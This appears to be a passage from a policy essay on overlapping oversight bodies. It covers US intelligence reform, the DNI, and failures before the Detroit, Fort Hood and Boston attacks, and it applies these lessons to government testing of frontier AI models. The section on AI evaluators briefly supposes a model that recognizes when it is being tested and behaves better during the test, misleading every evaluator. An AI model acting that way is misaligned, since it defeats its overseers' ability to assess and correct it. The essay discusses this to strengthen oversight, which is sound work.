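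In the basic version, *n* bodies all see the same problem. If at least one acts, they all receive a benefit *B*. Each body that acts loses *C*, which is smaller than *B*. If none acts, they all receive nothing. A body on its own will always act, because *B* − *C* is greater than zero.

With two or more bodies, each has to guess what the others will do. Let *r* be the chance that any one of them holds back. A body that acts is certain to receive *B* − *C*. A body that holds back receives *B*, unless all *n* − 1 of the others hold back too, so on average it receives *B*(1 − *r*ⁿ⁻¹). In a mixed equilibrium, where each body acts only some of the time and has no reason to change, the two choices must be equally good:

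*B* − *C* = *B*(1 − *r*ⁿ⁻¹), which gives *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = *C*/*B*

The chance that nobody acts is *r*ⁿ, which equals (*C*/*B*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, two bodies each hold back a quarter of the time, and the chance that neither acts is about 6 percent. With three bodies, each holds back half the time, and the chance that none acts is 12.5 percent. With ten it is 21 percent, and it approaches 25 percent as the number grows. Adding overseers makes inaction more likely here, even though all of them know about the problem and want it solved.

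There are also equilibria in which one particular body always acts and the others rely on it to act. These avoid the problem entirely, but every body needs to know which one that is. Naming a lead official is a simple way to tell them. George Tenet's 1998 memo on al Qaeda failed to do this because the CIA and the NSA each read it as an order to somebody else.

The model overstates the difficulty in some ways, since real agencies can call each other, and one that waits at first can still act later if no other agency has. But it also assumes that a single decision-maker will recognize the problem, which makes relying on one look safer than it is. A lead official who wrongly thinks a warning is harmless will do nothing, even with a clear duty to act.

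How much an overseer loses by acting matters at least as much as the number of overseers. If that loss falls from a quarter of the benefit to a twenty-fifth, the chance that none of three bodies acts drops from 12.5 percent to 0.8 percent. An agency that could order a short delay without proving its whole case, or a tester who could report a danger without risking a career, would have less reason to wait for somebody else.

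### The overlapping committees of Congress

In 2004, the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, according to the 9/11 Commission. An expert witness told the Commission that this was perhaps the biggest single obstacle to the department's development. The Commission wanted each house to choose one main committee to oversee the department.

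The commissioners also proposed smaller intelligence committees, with perhaps seven or nine members in each house, so that every member would feel more responsible for the quality of the work. They wanted responsibility to be less diffuse within each committee as well as between committees. They warned that divided oversight in Congress could undo the unity that a national intelligence director was supposed to bring.

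Congress turned down the Commission's main plans for consolidating intelligence oversight. The Senate did agree in October 2004 to set up an intelligence subcommittee within its Appropriations Committee, but according to the House Intelligence Committee, the subcommittee still did not exist in August 2026. The intelligence committees authorize programs in one bill, while the appropriators fund most of them in the defense spending bill, and the two bills often conflict.

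A witness at the House committee's hearing in May 2026 said the committee had tried to give priority to several programs for gathering intelligence from satellites and aircraft but could not get the appropriators to pay for them. Another witness found testifying before both groups cumbersome and thought the divided process weakened the sense of urgency. Their complaint is mainly that two bodies must agree before anything happens, which is different from having two bodies that can each warn of a problem. If two committees each independently support a good program 80 percent of the time, both will support it only 64 percent of the time.

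The best statistical evidence on committee overlap comes from *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014), which surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus about who influenced their agencies' policies. According to Vanderbilt University's (2014) summary, the more committees were involved in monitoring and directing an agency, the less influence Congress had compared with the president. Jennifer Selin wrote in a policy brief that overlapping jurisdictions let individual members work on issues that matter to their voters but make it harder for Congress as a whole to respond to the executive branch.

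This supports the Commission's criticism, with some limits. The survey recorded executives' opinions of who had influence, and executives may not notice all the ways Congress affects them. Important issues could also attract both more committees and more attention from the president, in which case the committees would not be the cause of the president's advantage. Clinton and colleagues compared influence within agencies as well as between them, so the result is less likely to reflect only differences between, say, the Defense Department and a small regulator.

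The larger limit is that influencing a department is different from noticing its failures. Eighty-eight committees might find more problems in a department than two would, yet be less able to get it to change. It also isn't obvious that members of Congress shirk in Sagan's sense. They fight hard to keep their jurisdictions, and the Commission compared the importance of a committee assignment to that of a member's district map. Congress is better evidence that many overseers struggle to act together than that each one stops looking for problems.

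### Where AI evaluators could share a blind spot

Aviation engineers have repeatedly seen failures that they thought redundancy had ruled out. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines below the cloud and landed safely in Jakarta. Downer uses the case to show that parts that are reliable in ordinary conditions may all fail together in conditions nobody considered.

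A common benchmark would be the most obvious shared blind spot in AI testing. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers. On its first flight, in June 1996, one computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to the other, which failed in the same way. The rocket broke up 39 seconds after launch. If the Treasury, the NSA and CISA all relied on the cyber benchmark they designed together, all three would miss any weakness it does not test. Repeating the benchmark at each agency would catch only errors in how it was run.

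Evaluators who use completely different tests could still make the same mistake if they all depend on the developer for access and information. They might all test the same version of a model under the same restrictions, and the developer might later release a version that behaves differently. If they rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model or what went wrong during internal testing, one omission would affect every evaluation. The intelligence agencies' shared dependence on Curveball before the Iraq war had a similar effect. A model that could recognize a test and behave better during it would also mislead every evaluator, even if the developer were honest.

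Evaluators may also share people and habits. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner on which several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and left the same seals out of each. AI evaluators who trained at the same few companies might know the same tricks for drawing out a model's abilities and stop trying at about the same point. They would then all conclude that the model could not do something when they had only failed to get it to.

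*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman 2006) distinguishes failures with a common outside cause from those that spread from one part to another. Yellman thought an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, but his distinction is still useful for the agencies. If a developer gives the agencies the same misleading file, their failures have a common outside cause, and the remedy is another source of information. If CAISI wrongly declares a model safe and the NSA then examines it less closely, the mistake can spread from one overseer to the other. The agencies could prevent that by recording their own findings before seeing each other's.

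Engineers try to make backups independent by designing them differently. Experiments suggest this works better than using identical parts but falls short of true independence. Separate teams with similar training often arrive at similar designs, and even different designs may fail under the same conditions. A stronger approach is to give each backup a different kind of input. Navy navigators, for example, check a satellite position against bearings from landmarks. For AI, one overseer could test a model directly while another examined reports from the people and companies it had affected. In 2026, Hugging Face could detect the attack on its own systems without any information from OpenAI.

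Someone then has to decide between conflicting results, and that person may become a new weak point. In January 1989, one of the two engines on a British Midland 737 began to fail, and the crew shut down the other by mistake. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. The vibration gauges showed the mistake but, as Downer notes, the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for unreliability. A lead official who receives three conflicting evaluations could likewise dismiss the correct one because the office that produced it had been wrong before.

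Backups can also fail unnoticed while nobody is using them. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticized the 737's rudder control because a rarely used second part could break without anyone knowing. An office required to test models for biological dangers could likewise lose its experts and still appear on the organization chart as a safeguard.

Bunn's idea of learning from exercises could be adapted to find some of these weaknesses. An outside team could plant 100 known faults in test versions of models, without telling the evaluators which versions had them. If two evaluators each missed 20 faults independently, about four of those faults should be the same. If they missed 12 of the same faults, they would share a blind spot, and the government would have less protection than their separate scores suggested. Comparing their results with those of an evaluator who believed nobody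 else was checking might also show how much the two had slackened. But the exercise could only test how well evaluators find the kinds of fault the outside team had thought to plant.

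## What later attacks show about sharing and duplicating analysis

Attacks after 2004 tested the reformed intelligence agencies without notice, and official reviews later recorded who had held which information. Three cases are especially useful: the shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009; the attempted bombing of a Detroit-bound airliner seven weeks later; and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013.

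A warning can fail in four ways: the government never collects the information, an agency collects it but doesn't share it with the people who need it, analysts can see all the parts but don't connect them, or officials receive a warning but don't act on it. Better sharing directly fixes only the second failure.

### The Detroit airliner

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it descended toward Detroit. The device caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organized the plot.

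On November 18, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father told officers at the US embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Other reports, most of them gathered from mid-October onward, concerned the plans of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and an associate of the group whom analysts had only partly identified. An analyst who realized that this associate was Abdulmutallab might have had enough evidence to keep him off the plane he tried to bomb on December 25.

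In a summary of its own review published that January, the White House (2010) found that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all this information before the attack. The government had given the two agencies overlapping duties. The NCTC had the primary role in analyzing terrorist threats, while the CIA kept its own analysts to support its overseas operations and warn its leaders. The White House called this "intentional redundancy" and thought it should have added a layer of protection, but neither agency made the connection.

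One shared miss does not prove that the overlap was useless, since even independent overseers sometimes miss the same thing. What counts against the overlap is evidence that the two agencies failed for the same reasons, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) contains a good deal of it. The committee identified 14 points of failure, several of which affected both agencies:

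- Analysts at the NCTC, the CIA and the NSA were concentrating on threats to Americans in Yemen, not on a possible attack inside the United States.
- Reports lay in many separate databases with poor search tools, so analysts often had to rely on memory to link them.
- Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, but CIA headquarters and the NCTC's watchlisting office both decided that the evidence did not meet the standard for any watchlist.

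The State Department should have been another check because it had its own duty to judge whether a foreigner was fit to enter the country. A misspelled name at first led its staff to believe that Abdulmutallab had no valid visa. The larger problem, according to the Senate committee, was that the department relied on the intelligence agencies' watchlist decision instead of making its own. The White House also assumed that the department would have revoked the visa only if the agencies had put him on a watchlist. In practice, the department therefore repeated the agencies' decision despite its legal duty to make a separate one.

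The case also tested the idea of a lead agency, a role the 2004 Act had given the NCTC. The Senate committee found that five years later, no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The NCTC told the committee in writing that "no one entity" was solely responsible for connecting separate pieces of intelligence, or solely accountable for failing to do so. The NCTC concentrated on broad assessments for senior officials. Its daily threat report followed only the most serious threats, and no single NCTC office examined the rest. Its watchlisting staff created a basic record for Abdulmutallab but did not look for more information about him, because they usually processed only what other agencies sent.

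The White House similarly found that, although several warning systems overlapped, no part of the government had taken charge of the reports about this plot and ensured that every lead was pursued. White House staff had not noticed the gap either. The White House wanted a process for tracking leads and holding agencies accountable, but it saw no need for another reorganization. John Brennan, the presidential adviser who led the review, had been the NCTC's first interim director, so he had some stake in that judgment. In the *Presidential Memorandum Regarding 12/25/2009 Attempted Terrorist Attack*, President Barack Obama ordered officials to clarify the agencies' roles and made Brennan accountable for progress. Making Brennan accountable for the reforms did not put one person in charge of each threat.

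Two Republican members of the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, called duplicate analysis a valuable check that can catch one agency's oversights. But they thought it could not replace "one primary agency" with ultimate responsibility, a job they believed Congress had already given the NCTC. Their position is persuasive but incomplete. A lead agency can follow up every case while other agencies look for what it misses, but the NCTC did not believe it was the lead, even though Congress had given it that role in law.

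The reviews disagree about information sharing, but their accounts mostly fit together. The White House concluded that poor sharing did not appear to have contributed to the failure. The Senate committee found that the CIA did not distribute a key report until after the attack, and that a misconfigured computer profile kept an FBI analyst from opening relevant reports. The CIA and NCTC analysts whose duties overlapped had the information, and their agencies, which had the best chance to catch the plot, failed for other reasons. Poor sharing removed some additional chances by keeping the information from other people who might have spotted the connection.

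### Fort Hood

On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Malik Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood. The FBI had known for more than ten months that he was writing to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric it was already investigating. The FBI's director asked William Webster, who had led the FBI and later the CIA, to find out what had gone wrong.

The Webster Commission traced much of the failure to two of the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, local units that include officers on loan from other agencies. The San Diego unit was investigating Aulaqi and obtained two messages that Hasan sent him in December 2008 and on January 1, 2009. On January 7 it asked the Washington unit to look into Hasan, who then worked at an Army hospital there.

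The Washington supervisor took nearly 50 days to read and assign the request. The officer who received it, on loan from the Defense Department, waited another 90 days to read it, then completed the assessment in four hours. He found Army records praising Hasan's research on Islam and concluded that the messages were part of that research. He and his supervisor decided against an interview, partly because it might harm Hasan's career.

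In the meantime, San Diego had collected 14 more messages from Hasan and two replies from Aulaqi. The Washington officer did not know that the database holding them existed, so he did not search it. San Diego assumed that he had, while Washington assumed that San Diego would forward anything important. When San Diego complained that the assessment looked "a little slim", Washington offered to reconsider if San Diego requested a specific action, but neither office did anything further.

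The Webster Commission found that each office thought the other was responsible and had the final say. FBI policy did not specify which office was responsible for such a request. The San Diego agent did not want to be "the heavy" with a colleague, so he asked a Defense Department officer on his task force to call the officer in Washington. Nobody took the dispute to FBI headquarters, which could have settled it.

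This diffusion of responsibility occurred inside a single agency with a single director. Merging overseers therefore does not remove the problem if the merged body still has several offices and no rule about which one must finish a case. A superior who could settle disputes did not help either, because nobody below told headquarters about the dispute.

The Army had its own warning signs about Hasan. In *A Ticking Time Bomb*, a Senate report on the shooting, Lieberman and Collins (2011) found that an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb". Yet his official evaluations praised his preoccupation with violent extremism as research. The Washington task force relied on such records without knowing about the Army's local concerns, and it never told Hasan's commanders about his messages to Aulaqi. Lieberman and Collins concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department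 together had enough information to detect his radicalization, although neither knew the time, place or nature of the attack. The information was enough to investigate or discipline him, but not to foresee a shooting.

The task forces were supposed to prevent this kind of separation by putting people from several agencies in one office. But the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found that officers on loan to the task forces lacked access to key databases, and worried that the FBI was treating them as extra staff for its own investigations. The FBI and the Defense Department also disagreed about which should lead terrorism investigations of service members.

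### The Boston Marathon

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 200. Russia had warned the United States about one of the bombers, Tamerlan Tsarnaev, in 2011. The FBI looked into him then and found no link to terrorism.

Four inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, examined how the agencies had handled and shared information before the Boston bombing. The Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum's *Statement of the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2014) announced their classified report and a public summary. The inspectors general concluded that the FBI, the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the NCTC "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately", as quoted in The Hill's *Justice report avoids faulting agencies for Boston bombing*.

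The inspectors did find that the investigation could have been more thorough. According to the Associated Press' *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack*, they also found that Russia had held back some information until after the Boston bombing, and they thought it impossible to know whether doing anything differently would have prevented the attack. Courthouse News reported that the NCTC's director, in a letter attached to the report, wrote that the review had revealed nothing that would have exposed the plot beforehand. He was defending his own center, but the inspectors' findings are broadly consistent with his view.

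The main problem in the Boston case was therefore that the government had not collected the information. A second analyst reading the same file would probably have reached the same conclusion, though a second investigator might have helped by asking new questions. Duplicating an investigation, however, costs more than duplicating analysis.

The table gives the main failure in each case and the others that contributed to it.

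| Case | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit, 2009 | Not joined: CIA and NCTC analysts could see the parts but did not connect them | Not shared: the CIA distributed a report late. Not acted on: nobody followed up every lead, and the visa stayed valid |
| Fort Hood, 2009 | Not shared: the Army's concerns did not reach the FBI investigators, and Hasan's messages did not reach his commanders | Not joined: the FBI did not link his later messages to the first two. Not acted on: both task forces dropped the dispute |
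| Boston, 2013 | Not collected: Russia withheld information, and the investigation could have gone further | The inspectors general found no major failure of sharing |

Different failures need different remedies. Wider access to records might have changed the result at Fort Hood, but the main analysts in the Detroit case already had access. In 2012 the government issued new guidelines that let the NCTC obtain and keep more data from federal databases. The House Intelligence Committee attributes the guidelines partly to both 2009 attacks, although they address the Fort Hood problem much better than the Detroit one. More data can even make it harder to connect related pieces of information, because analysts have more to search. The committee also notes that the change raised concerns about Americans' privacy.

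### Did organization cause the failure in 2001?

The reform rested on the belief that bad organization had let the September 11 plot succeed. The political scientist Amy Zegart made the most detailed case for this in her 2007 book *Spying Blind*. She counted 23 chances to disrupt the plot, 11 for the CIA and 12 for the FBI, and found that the agencies missed all of them. She argued that so many misses in two agencies point to faults in how the agencies worked, not just to a few careless people.

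Zegart also examined a dozen studies of American security published between the end of the Cold War and the attacks. The studies contained 340 recommendations for improving intelligence, and the government took no action on 268 of them, or 79 percent. Officials had known about many of the weaknesses for years and failed to correct them. In a later essay for the 2023 roundtable by Immerman and colleagues, she traced some of the flaws to the way Congress and the president had designed the agencies at the start of the Cold War.

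Two other political scientists, Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, argued in *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (2005) that the 9/11 Commission's remedies did not follow from its diagnosis. Richard Posner had made a similar objection a year earlier. The Commission's own report partly supports this objection. One of its main findings was a failure of imagination, and a new director with power over budgets would not obviously make analysts more imaginative. Some of its examples, such as the NSA's failure to search its own database for one of the future hijackers, were failures within a single agency.

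Zegart's numbers do not rule out this objection. A count of missed opportunities depends on what counts as an opportunity, and the Commission listed ten for the same plot. The misses were also connected, because an agency that loses a suspect in January has fewer chances to find him in March. The 268 neglected recommendations show that the agencies resisted change, but some may have been bad ideas, and adopting them all might not have exposed the plot.

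Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who edits a journal on intelligence, argues in his essay for the same roundtable that September 11 was more a problem of policy, or of the connection between policy and intelligence, than of intelligence itself. He adds that better intelligence does not necessarily lead to better results. The Detroit case gives his view some support, because a checkpoint able to detect Abdulmutallab's bomb, which contained no metal, might have stopped him even if no analyst had heard of him.

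The later attacks allow a partial test of these views. If the main cause was the lack of a center and the barriers between agencies, creating the center and lowering the barriers should have made similar failures less likely. The White House maintained in 2010 that Detroit was different from 2001 because the old barriers to sharing had largely gone. Chambliss and Burr, who had both taken part in the congressional inquiry into September 11, replied that nobody was in charge of tracking every threat, which was essentially the fault the 9/11 Commission had found. Both claims can be right, because the reform gave analysts much better access to information but did not settle who had to act on it.

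That supports a narrow version of Zegart's argument, in which organization means who must finish a case, how long that person has and where a dispute goes next. The record gives less support to the idea that moving agencies under a new head will settle these questions, since the two FBI offices in the Hasan case already had the same head. A written rule about who owned the case, a deadline for reading the request and a duty to report disagreements to headquarters would have addressed their failure more directly, and none of these needed an act of Congress.

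### Hindsight and unreported successes

Every review of a failure begins with knowledge of who the attacker was, which analysts lacked beforehand. Officials repeatedly told the Senate committee that the reports on Abdulmutallab had been among thousands of others, and that other threats had looked more pressing. The committee accepted that it had the benefit of "20-20 hindsight".

Suppose the agencies receive fragmentary reports about 10,000 people in a year, five of whom are planning attacks. A rule that flagged four of the five plotters and 2 percent of the others would send investigators after about 204 people, 200 of them harmless. After an attack, a reviewer sees the one ignored report that was correct, but not the many similar reports that analysts were right to ignore.

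Judging officials by a standard written before the attack is one protection against hindsight. The Webster Commission did this for Fort Hood. In September 2009, four months after the assessment of Hasan but six weeks before the shooting, the FBI told its field offices which basic checks it expected in such cases. The Washington office fell short of this standard because it had not searched the FBI's databases for other messages from Hasan's email account. But the standard did not require an interview, and the commission excused the San Diego office for not repeating a search that San Diego believed Washington had made. In announcing the findings, the Department of Justice emphasized that the people involved made mistakes but acted with good intent.

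As another protection, the House Intelligence Committee recommends that agencies compare their failures with the times when they were right. Agencies often study their failures but do less to make this comparison. The committee wants them to ask whether evidence existed that would have disproved a theory, and whether the same reports would have led to a different judgment about another country. Such a review would show whether analysts had ignored a good signal or had correctly ignored one that was usually worthless.

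The committee thinks that many of the NCTC's successes probably go unreported, because good news gets little coverage and agencies have to protect their sources. The White House similarly said in 2010 that the public would never hear about many foiled plots. Both had reasons to defend the system, and outsiders cannot check the claim. It is still likely to be partly true, since a bomb on an airliner is much more likely to become public than a refused visa.

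The number of attacks since 2004 is not a good measure either. The House committee points out that many later attackers radicalized at home, mostly alone, and had few of the foreign contacts that the reformed agencies were built to find. An attacker who legally buys a gun and tells nobody about his plans may leave no information for an analyst to connect. The 9/11 Commission had warned that no government could stop every attack.

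For these reasons, the public reviews cannot show how often overlapping agencies fail, though they are good evidence of how they fail. To find out whether the overlap between the CIA and the NCTC is worthwhile, the government would need to count the plots that one agency caught after the other had missed them. A list of famous failures excludes such plots by definition, but the government may have the records to count them.

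### Where information sharing stands

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, keeps a High Risk List of areas that need urgent attention. Chris Mihm of GAO recalled in an interview that the agency added terrorism information sharing to the list in 2005. GAO removed it on February 15, 2017, seven years after the White House had declared the old barriers to sharing largely overcome (GAO 2017).

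GAO's *Terrorism-Related Information Sharing* reports that the government had completed nine action items, addressing the concerns that had put the subject on the list. GAO still saw some risk and a need for continued oversight. The completed items are reasonable evidence that agencies built better ways to exchange information, but weaker evidence that they detect more plots as a result, since access to information did not prevent the failure in the Detroit case.

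In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee also found that sharing had greatly improved since 2001, partly because technology gives more people access to reports. The wall between intelligence and law enforcement is no longer impassable. But some operational details still do not qualify for a formal report, so they may never reach an analyst elsewhere who needs them. In the Mihdhar and Hazmi case, the CIA did not distribute reports containing such details from its early tracking of a future September 11 hijacker.

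The committee also reported that intelligence agencies have recently been publishing more analysis that their own leaders can see but other agencies cannot. If two agencies never see each other's conclusions, nobody will discover that they disagree, and the government loses one of the main benefits of overlap.

Some agencies have also responded to disputes over jurisdiction by creating new compartments, categories of secret information open only to people on an approved list. The committee says these cause gaps across the intelligence community and have prevented progress against some threats. It gives no figures for the compartments or the internal reports, so the size of the problem is unclear. But its members see classified material that outside critics cannot, and the finding is awkward for the committee because it has overseen these agencies throughout.

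Overclassification, meaning more secrecy than the information requires, affects people outside the intelligence community most. The committee found that overclassification can keep timely warnings from state and local police, and that experts in other federal departments may lack the clearances to see information they could help interpret. Leaks make this worse, because each one gives an agency a reason to restrict access further. Officials can be punished for sharing too much, but usually not for sharing too little. The committee wants agencies to reward staff for joint work and to review their classification rules, perhaps with help from AI.

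Frontier AI oversight could fail in the same ways. The company that made a model holds much of the evidence about it, so the government may never collect a warning that the company's engineers have already seen. The government may also find it hard to share the results of its own tests, because Executive Order 14409 classifies the cyber benchmark. The House committee says the intelligence agencies still need to share information better with departments outside the intelligence community, including the Commerce Department, which manages the reviews. If the NSA found a dangerous ability and the Commerce staff reviewing the same model were not cleared to see the result, they could continue their review without knowing what to look for. A bank regulator or a health agency might be in an even weaker position. The administration has not published rules on which civilian officials may see the scores,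 or on who must tell them when a score matters to their work.

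## Whether a coordinator with weak powers can coordinate

A coordinating official could write the missing rules on who may see the AI benchmark scores, but they would help only if the agencies followed them. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has had trouble getting agencies to comply since 2005. The 2004 Act made the DNI responsible for unifying the intelligence community but left most of its agencies inside departments run by other officials.

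### Money, people and priorities

The DNI has the most influence over money before Congress votes on it, because the DNI decides what goes into the common intelligence budget. Moving money afterward is harder, because the 2004 Act requires the approval of the White House budget office. Unless the department head agrees, the DNI must also take less than $150 million, and less than 5 percent of a department's or agency's share of that budget, in a single year. The DNI could therefore move just under $50 million from an agency with a $1 billion share, but just under $150 million, or 1.5 percent, from one with a $10 billion share, so the largest agencies have the most protection.

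The DNI also has a say in who runs the agencies, mainly when they are appointed. The Defense Secretary needs the DNI's agreement before recommending a new head of the NSA or of the two satellite agencies, and the DNI recommends candidates for CIA director to the president. The DNI cannot dismiss any of these officials. The Act also allows the DNI to transfer up to 100 people from other agencies to a new intelligence center during the center's first year.

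The DNI's authority over daily work is broader. The DNI sets priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence and settles conflicts between them. If diplomats want a satellite to photograph a port while the Navy wants it over a missile site, the DNI can decide which comes first, unless the president has approved some other arrangement with the Defense Secretary. But the DNI does not command the people who operate the satellite.

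Section 1018, which protects the responsibilities of department heads, applies to all of these powers. Congress did not define "abrogating" a responsibility, so almost any unwelcome instruction could start a legal argument. In 2008 President George W. Bush revised the main executive order on intelligence to make it harder to use such arguments to delay. Agencies must now carry out the DNI's directives unless a department head believes a directive violates section 1018 and takes the matter to the DNI, the National Security Council or the president.

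### How the office lost its powers before it opened

In late 2002 a presidential advisory board privately recommended a DNI with control over the budgets and leadership of the main intelligence agencies. According to Zelikow, who helped draft its report, the board said it would withdraw the idea if Bush did not want to grant those powers, because it considered the old arrangement better than putting a "bureaucratically impotent official" in charge.

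The 9/11 Commission proposed a national intelligence director with strong powers and a small staff. One commissioner, the former Navy secretary John Lehman, wanted no more than 500 people in the director's office. He also wanted the Pentagon's intelligence agencies to report to an undersecretary who would answer to both the Defense Secretary and the new director. Lehman was a friend of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and had gone over his draft with Rumsfeld's intelligence chief, so he hoped the Pentagon would accept it.

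In August 2004 the White House considered taking the NSA and the imagery agency out of the Defense Department. Their directors, Michael Hayden and James Clapper, were open to this, and Rumsfeld reprimanded them for it. Bush and his advisers thought the move would be too disruptive during one of the most violent periods of the Iraq war. The law Congress eventually passed gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) no direct control over the CIA either, and it left several of the DNI's budget powers unclear.

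Zelikow had urged his allies that October to take what they could get and improve it later. The Secretary of Defense was a precedent. The first one, in 1947, had an office but no department, and Congress made the job powerful over the following decade. Congress has done nothing comparable for the DNI in more than 20 years.

Weak law may be only part of the explanation. A White House options paper from August 2004 noted that the old Director of Central Intelligence had "never fully exercised" the budget authority he had. He generally approved what the agencies sent him without examining their budgets one by one, and more legal authority would not have helped a director who worked that way.

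### The dispute over station chiefs

In May 2009 Dennis Blair, the third DNI, issued a directive that would let him choose who represented the intelligence community in a foreign country. The CIA's station chief, its senior officer in the country, had traditionally filled that role. Choosing someone from another agency made most sense where, for example, the NSA did more of the work than the CIA. The next day Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his staff to disregard the directive.

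The 2004 Act did not clearly favor either the DNI or the CIA director. Under the Act, the DNI oversees relations with foreign intelligence services and the CIA director coordinates them under the DNI's direction, but the Act does not define "direction". The CIA argued that foreign services would be confused about who spoke for American intelligence. In November, about six months into the dispute, the White House decided that station chiefs would keep that role. Blair, the DNI, resigned the following May, after the attempted Detroit bombing and other disagreements with the White House.

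The dispute concerned a few posts and almost no money, and the Act arguably gave the DNI more authority over the CIA than over any other agency. Blair lost because the White House preferred the CIA's position. After that, any agency head with good access to the president had reason to think an appeal against the DNI could succeed.

A president can also strengthen a DNI without changing the law. Michael McConnell, Blair's predecessor, recalled telling Bush that he did not need to attend the Oval Office intelligence briefing every morning. Bush replied that the job was all about "informal authority", and that other officials would notice and respond accordingly if McConnell was the first person in the president's office and the last to leave. Zelikow thought McConnell was probably the most effective of the first four directors, helped by a White House that took an interest. Yet McConnell believed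 the office needed much stronger legal powers. The daily briefings also took time he could have spent managing the agencies.

### Turnover, growth and the cuts of 2025

Authority that rests on a personal relationship has to be rebuilt whenever the director or the president changes. From April 2005 to January 2025, the Senate confirmed seven directors, and several acting directors filled the gaps. Clapper and Avril Haines together served for more than ten of those years. None of the other five lasted two and a half years, and three people ran the office in 2020. Any director would struggle to carry out a difficult reform of budgets or careers in so short a time, particularly when an agency could wait for the next director.

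The office meanwhile grew much larger than the several hundred people the Commission had wanted. It inherited about 1,000 people, roughly half of them from the CIA staff that had helped manage the intelligence community. The Act authorized another 500, and by 2024 the total was about 1,750. Some of this growth depends on what is counted, since the later figures include the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which the Commission had proposed separately from the director's own staff. The full total was still less than 1 percent of the intelligence community's government workforce, but even a small headquarters can take up much of other people's time with meetings and requests for reports.

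Three witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee in May 2026 that the office had grown too large. One of them, Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University's National Security Institute, wanted a "smaller, tighter" team that concentrated on the budget, its legal authorities and bringing the agencies together. His proposal was close to the Commission's original plan, in which the director would have fewer people and more control over money. Cutting the staff does not by itself give the director more control over money.

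In August 2025 DNI Tulsi Gabbard announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of September, saving more than $700 million a year. She called the office bloated and wanted to remove redundant work. The plan eliminated a group that studied long-term trends and a council for outside research. It also changed the centers for cyber threats and foreign influence operations, as well as the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments.

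The plan greatly reduced the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and moved its work to other parts of the office. Gabbard's office argued that the National Intelligence Council already followed weapons of mass destruction, and that global health was outside its core mission. The House committee understood the argument about redundancy but wanted the intelligence agencies to keep their expertise on such weapons and on biological threats. A year after the cuts, the committee reported that questions had arisen about whether the cuts had removed more than bloat and weakened the office's ability to oversee and integrate the agencies.

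Jay Clayton took over this smaller office in the summer of 2026. By October he was also leading the AI task force, which has named biosecurity as one of its three risk areas. He can still call on the office's remaining biosecurity specialists, but they no longer have a strong center of their own.

### The House committee's verdict and the record of the NCTC

The House committee still "strongly supports" having a DNI. It agrees with George Tenet, who held all three of the old director's jobs and later wrote that they were arguably too much for any one person. But it has three lasting concerns about the office: inconsistent management of the intelligence community, bureaucratic bloat, and doubt whether the DNI is really the president's principal intelligence adviser.

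The concern about management is partly about the DNI's power. In 2011 the 9/11 Commission's two leaders complained that the DNI's role in budgets and personnel was still "lamentably ambiguous". Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the committee in 2026 that these concerns arguably remained. Clearer budget powers would be the obvious remedy.

Changing the law would do less about the third concern, because the law already names the DNI as the principal adviser and some presidents have still preferred to listen to the CIA director. People the committee interviewed said the real adviser seemed to change with every administration. When a DNI was weak or uninterested in part of the job, the CIA director or another leader often filled the gap, which left the agencies unsure who was leading them.

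The committee is more positive about the NCTC, which it considers effective despite some early trouble. It thinks the center works better as an independent body than it would inside another agency. Zelikow also judged it an important innovation, because it worked across foreign and domestic intelligence and across federal and local government. He had designed much of it, and the committee oversees it, so neither is a neutral judge. Still, their praise for the center is more specific than for the DNI's office.

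One likely reason for the difference is that the NCTC has work of its own. It has analysts, a single subject and the government's central database of known and suspected international terrorists. Other agencies need its analysts and database whether or not they like being coordinated. The DNI, by contrast, spends much of the job trying to change how other agencies use their own staff and money.

The NCTC's predecessor had a harder start because it competed with the CIA's existing counterterrorism unit for the same scarce experts. Bush's advisory board had recommended building a national center on that unit, but Bush instead created a new center beside it in 2003. A new AI testing center could cause similar competition if it had to recruit from the NSA and the Commerce Department.

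Congress also barred the NCTC from directing operations and weakened its planning role, which Zelikow blames on "musicians who just didn't want to play in an orchestra." Before the Detroit attack, the center did not think it was responsible for following every threat to the end. It has been better at combining information than at making sure somebody acts on it.

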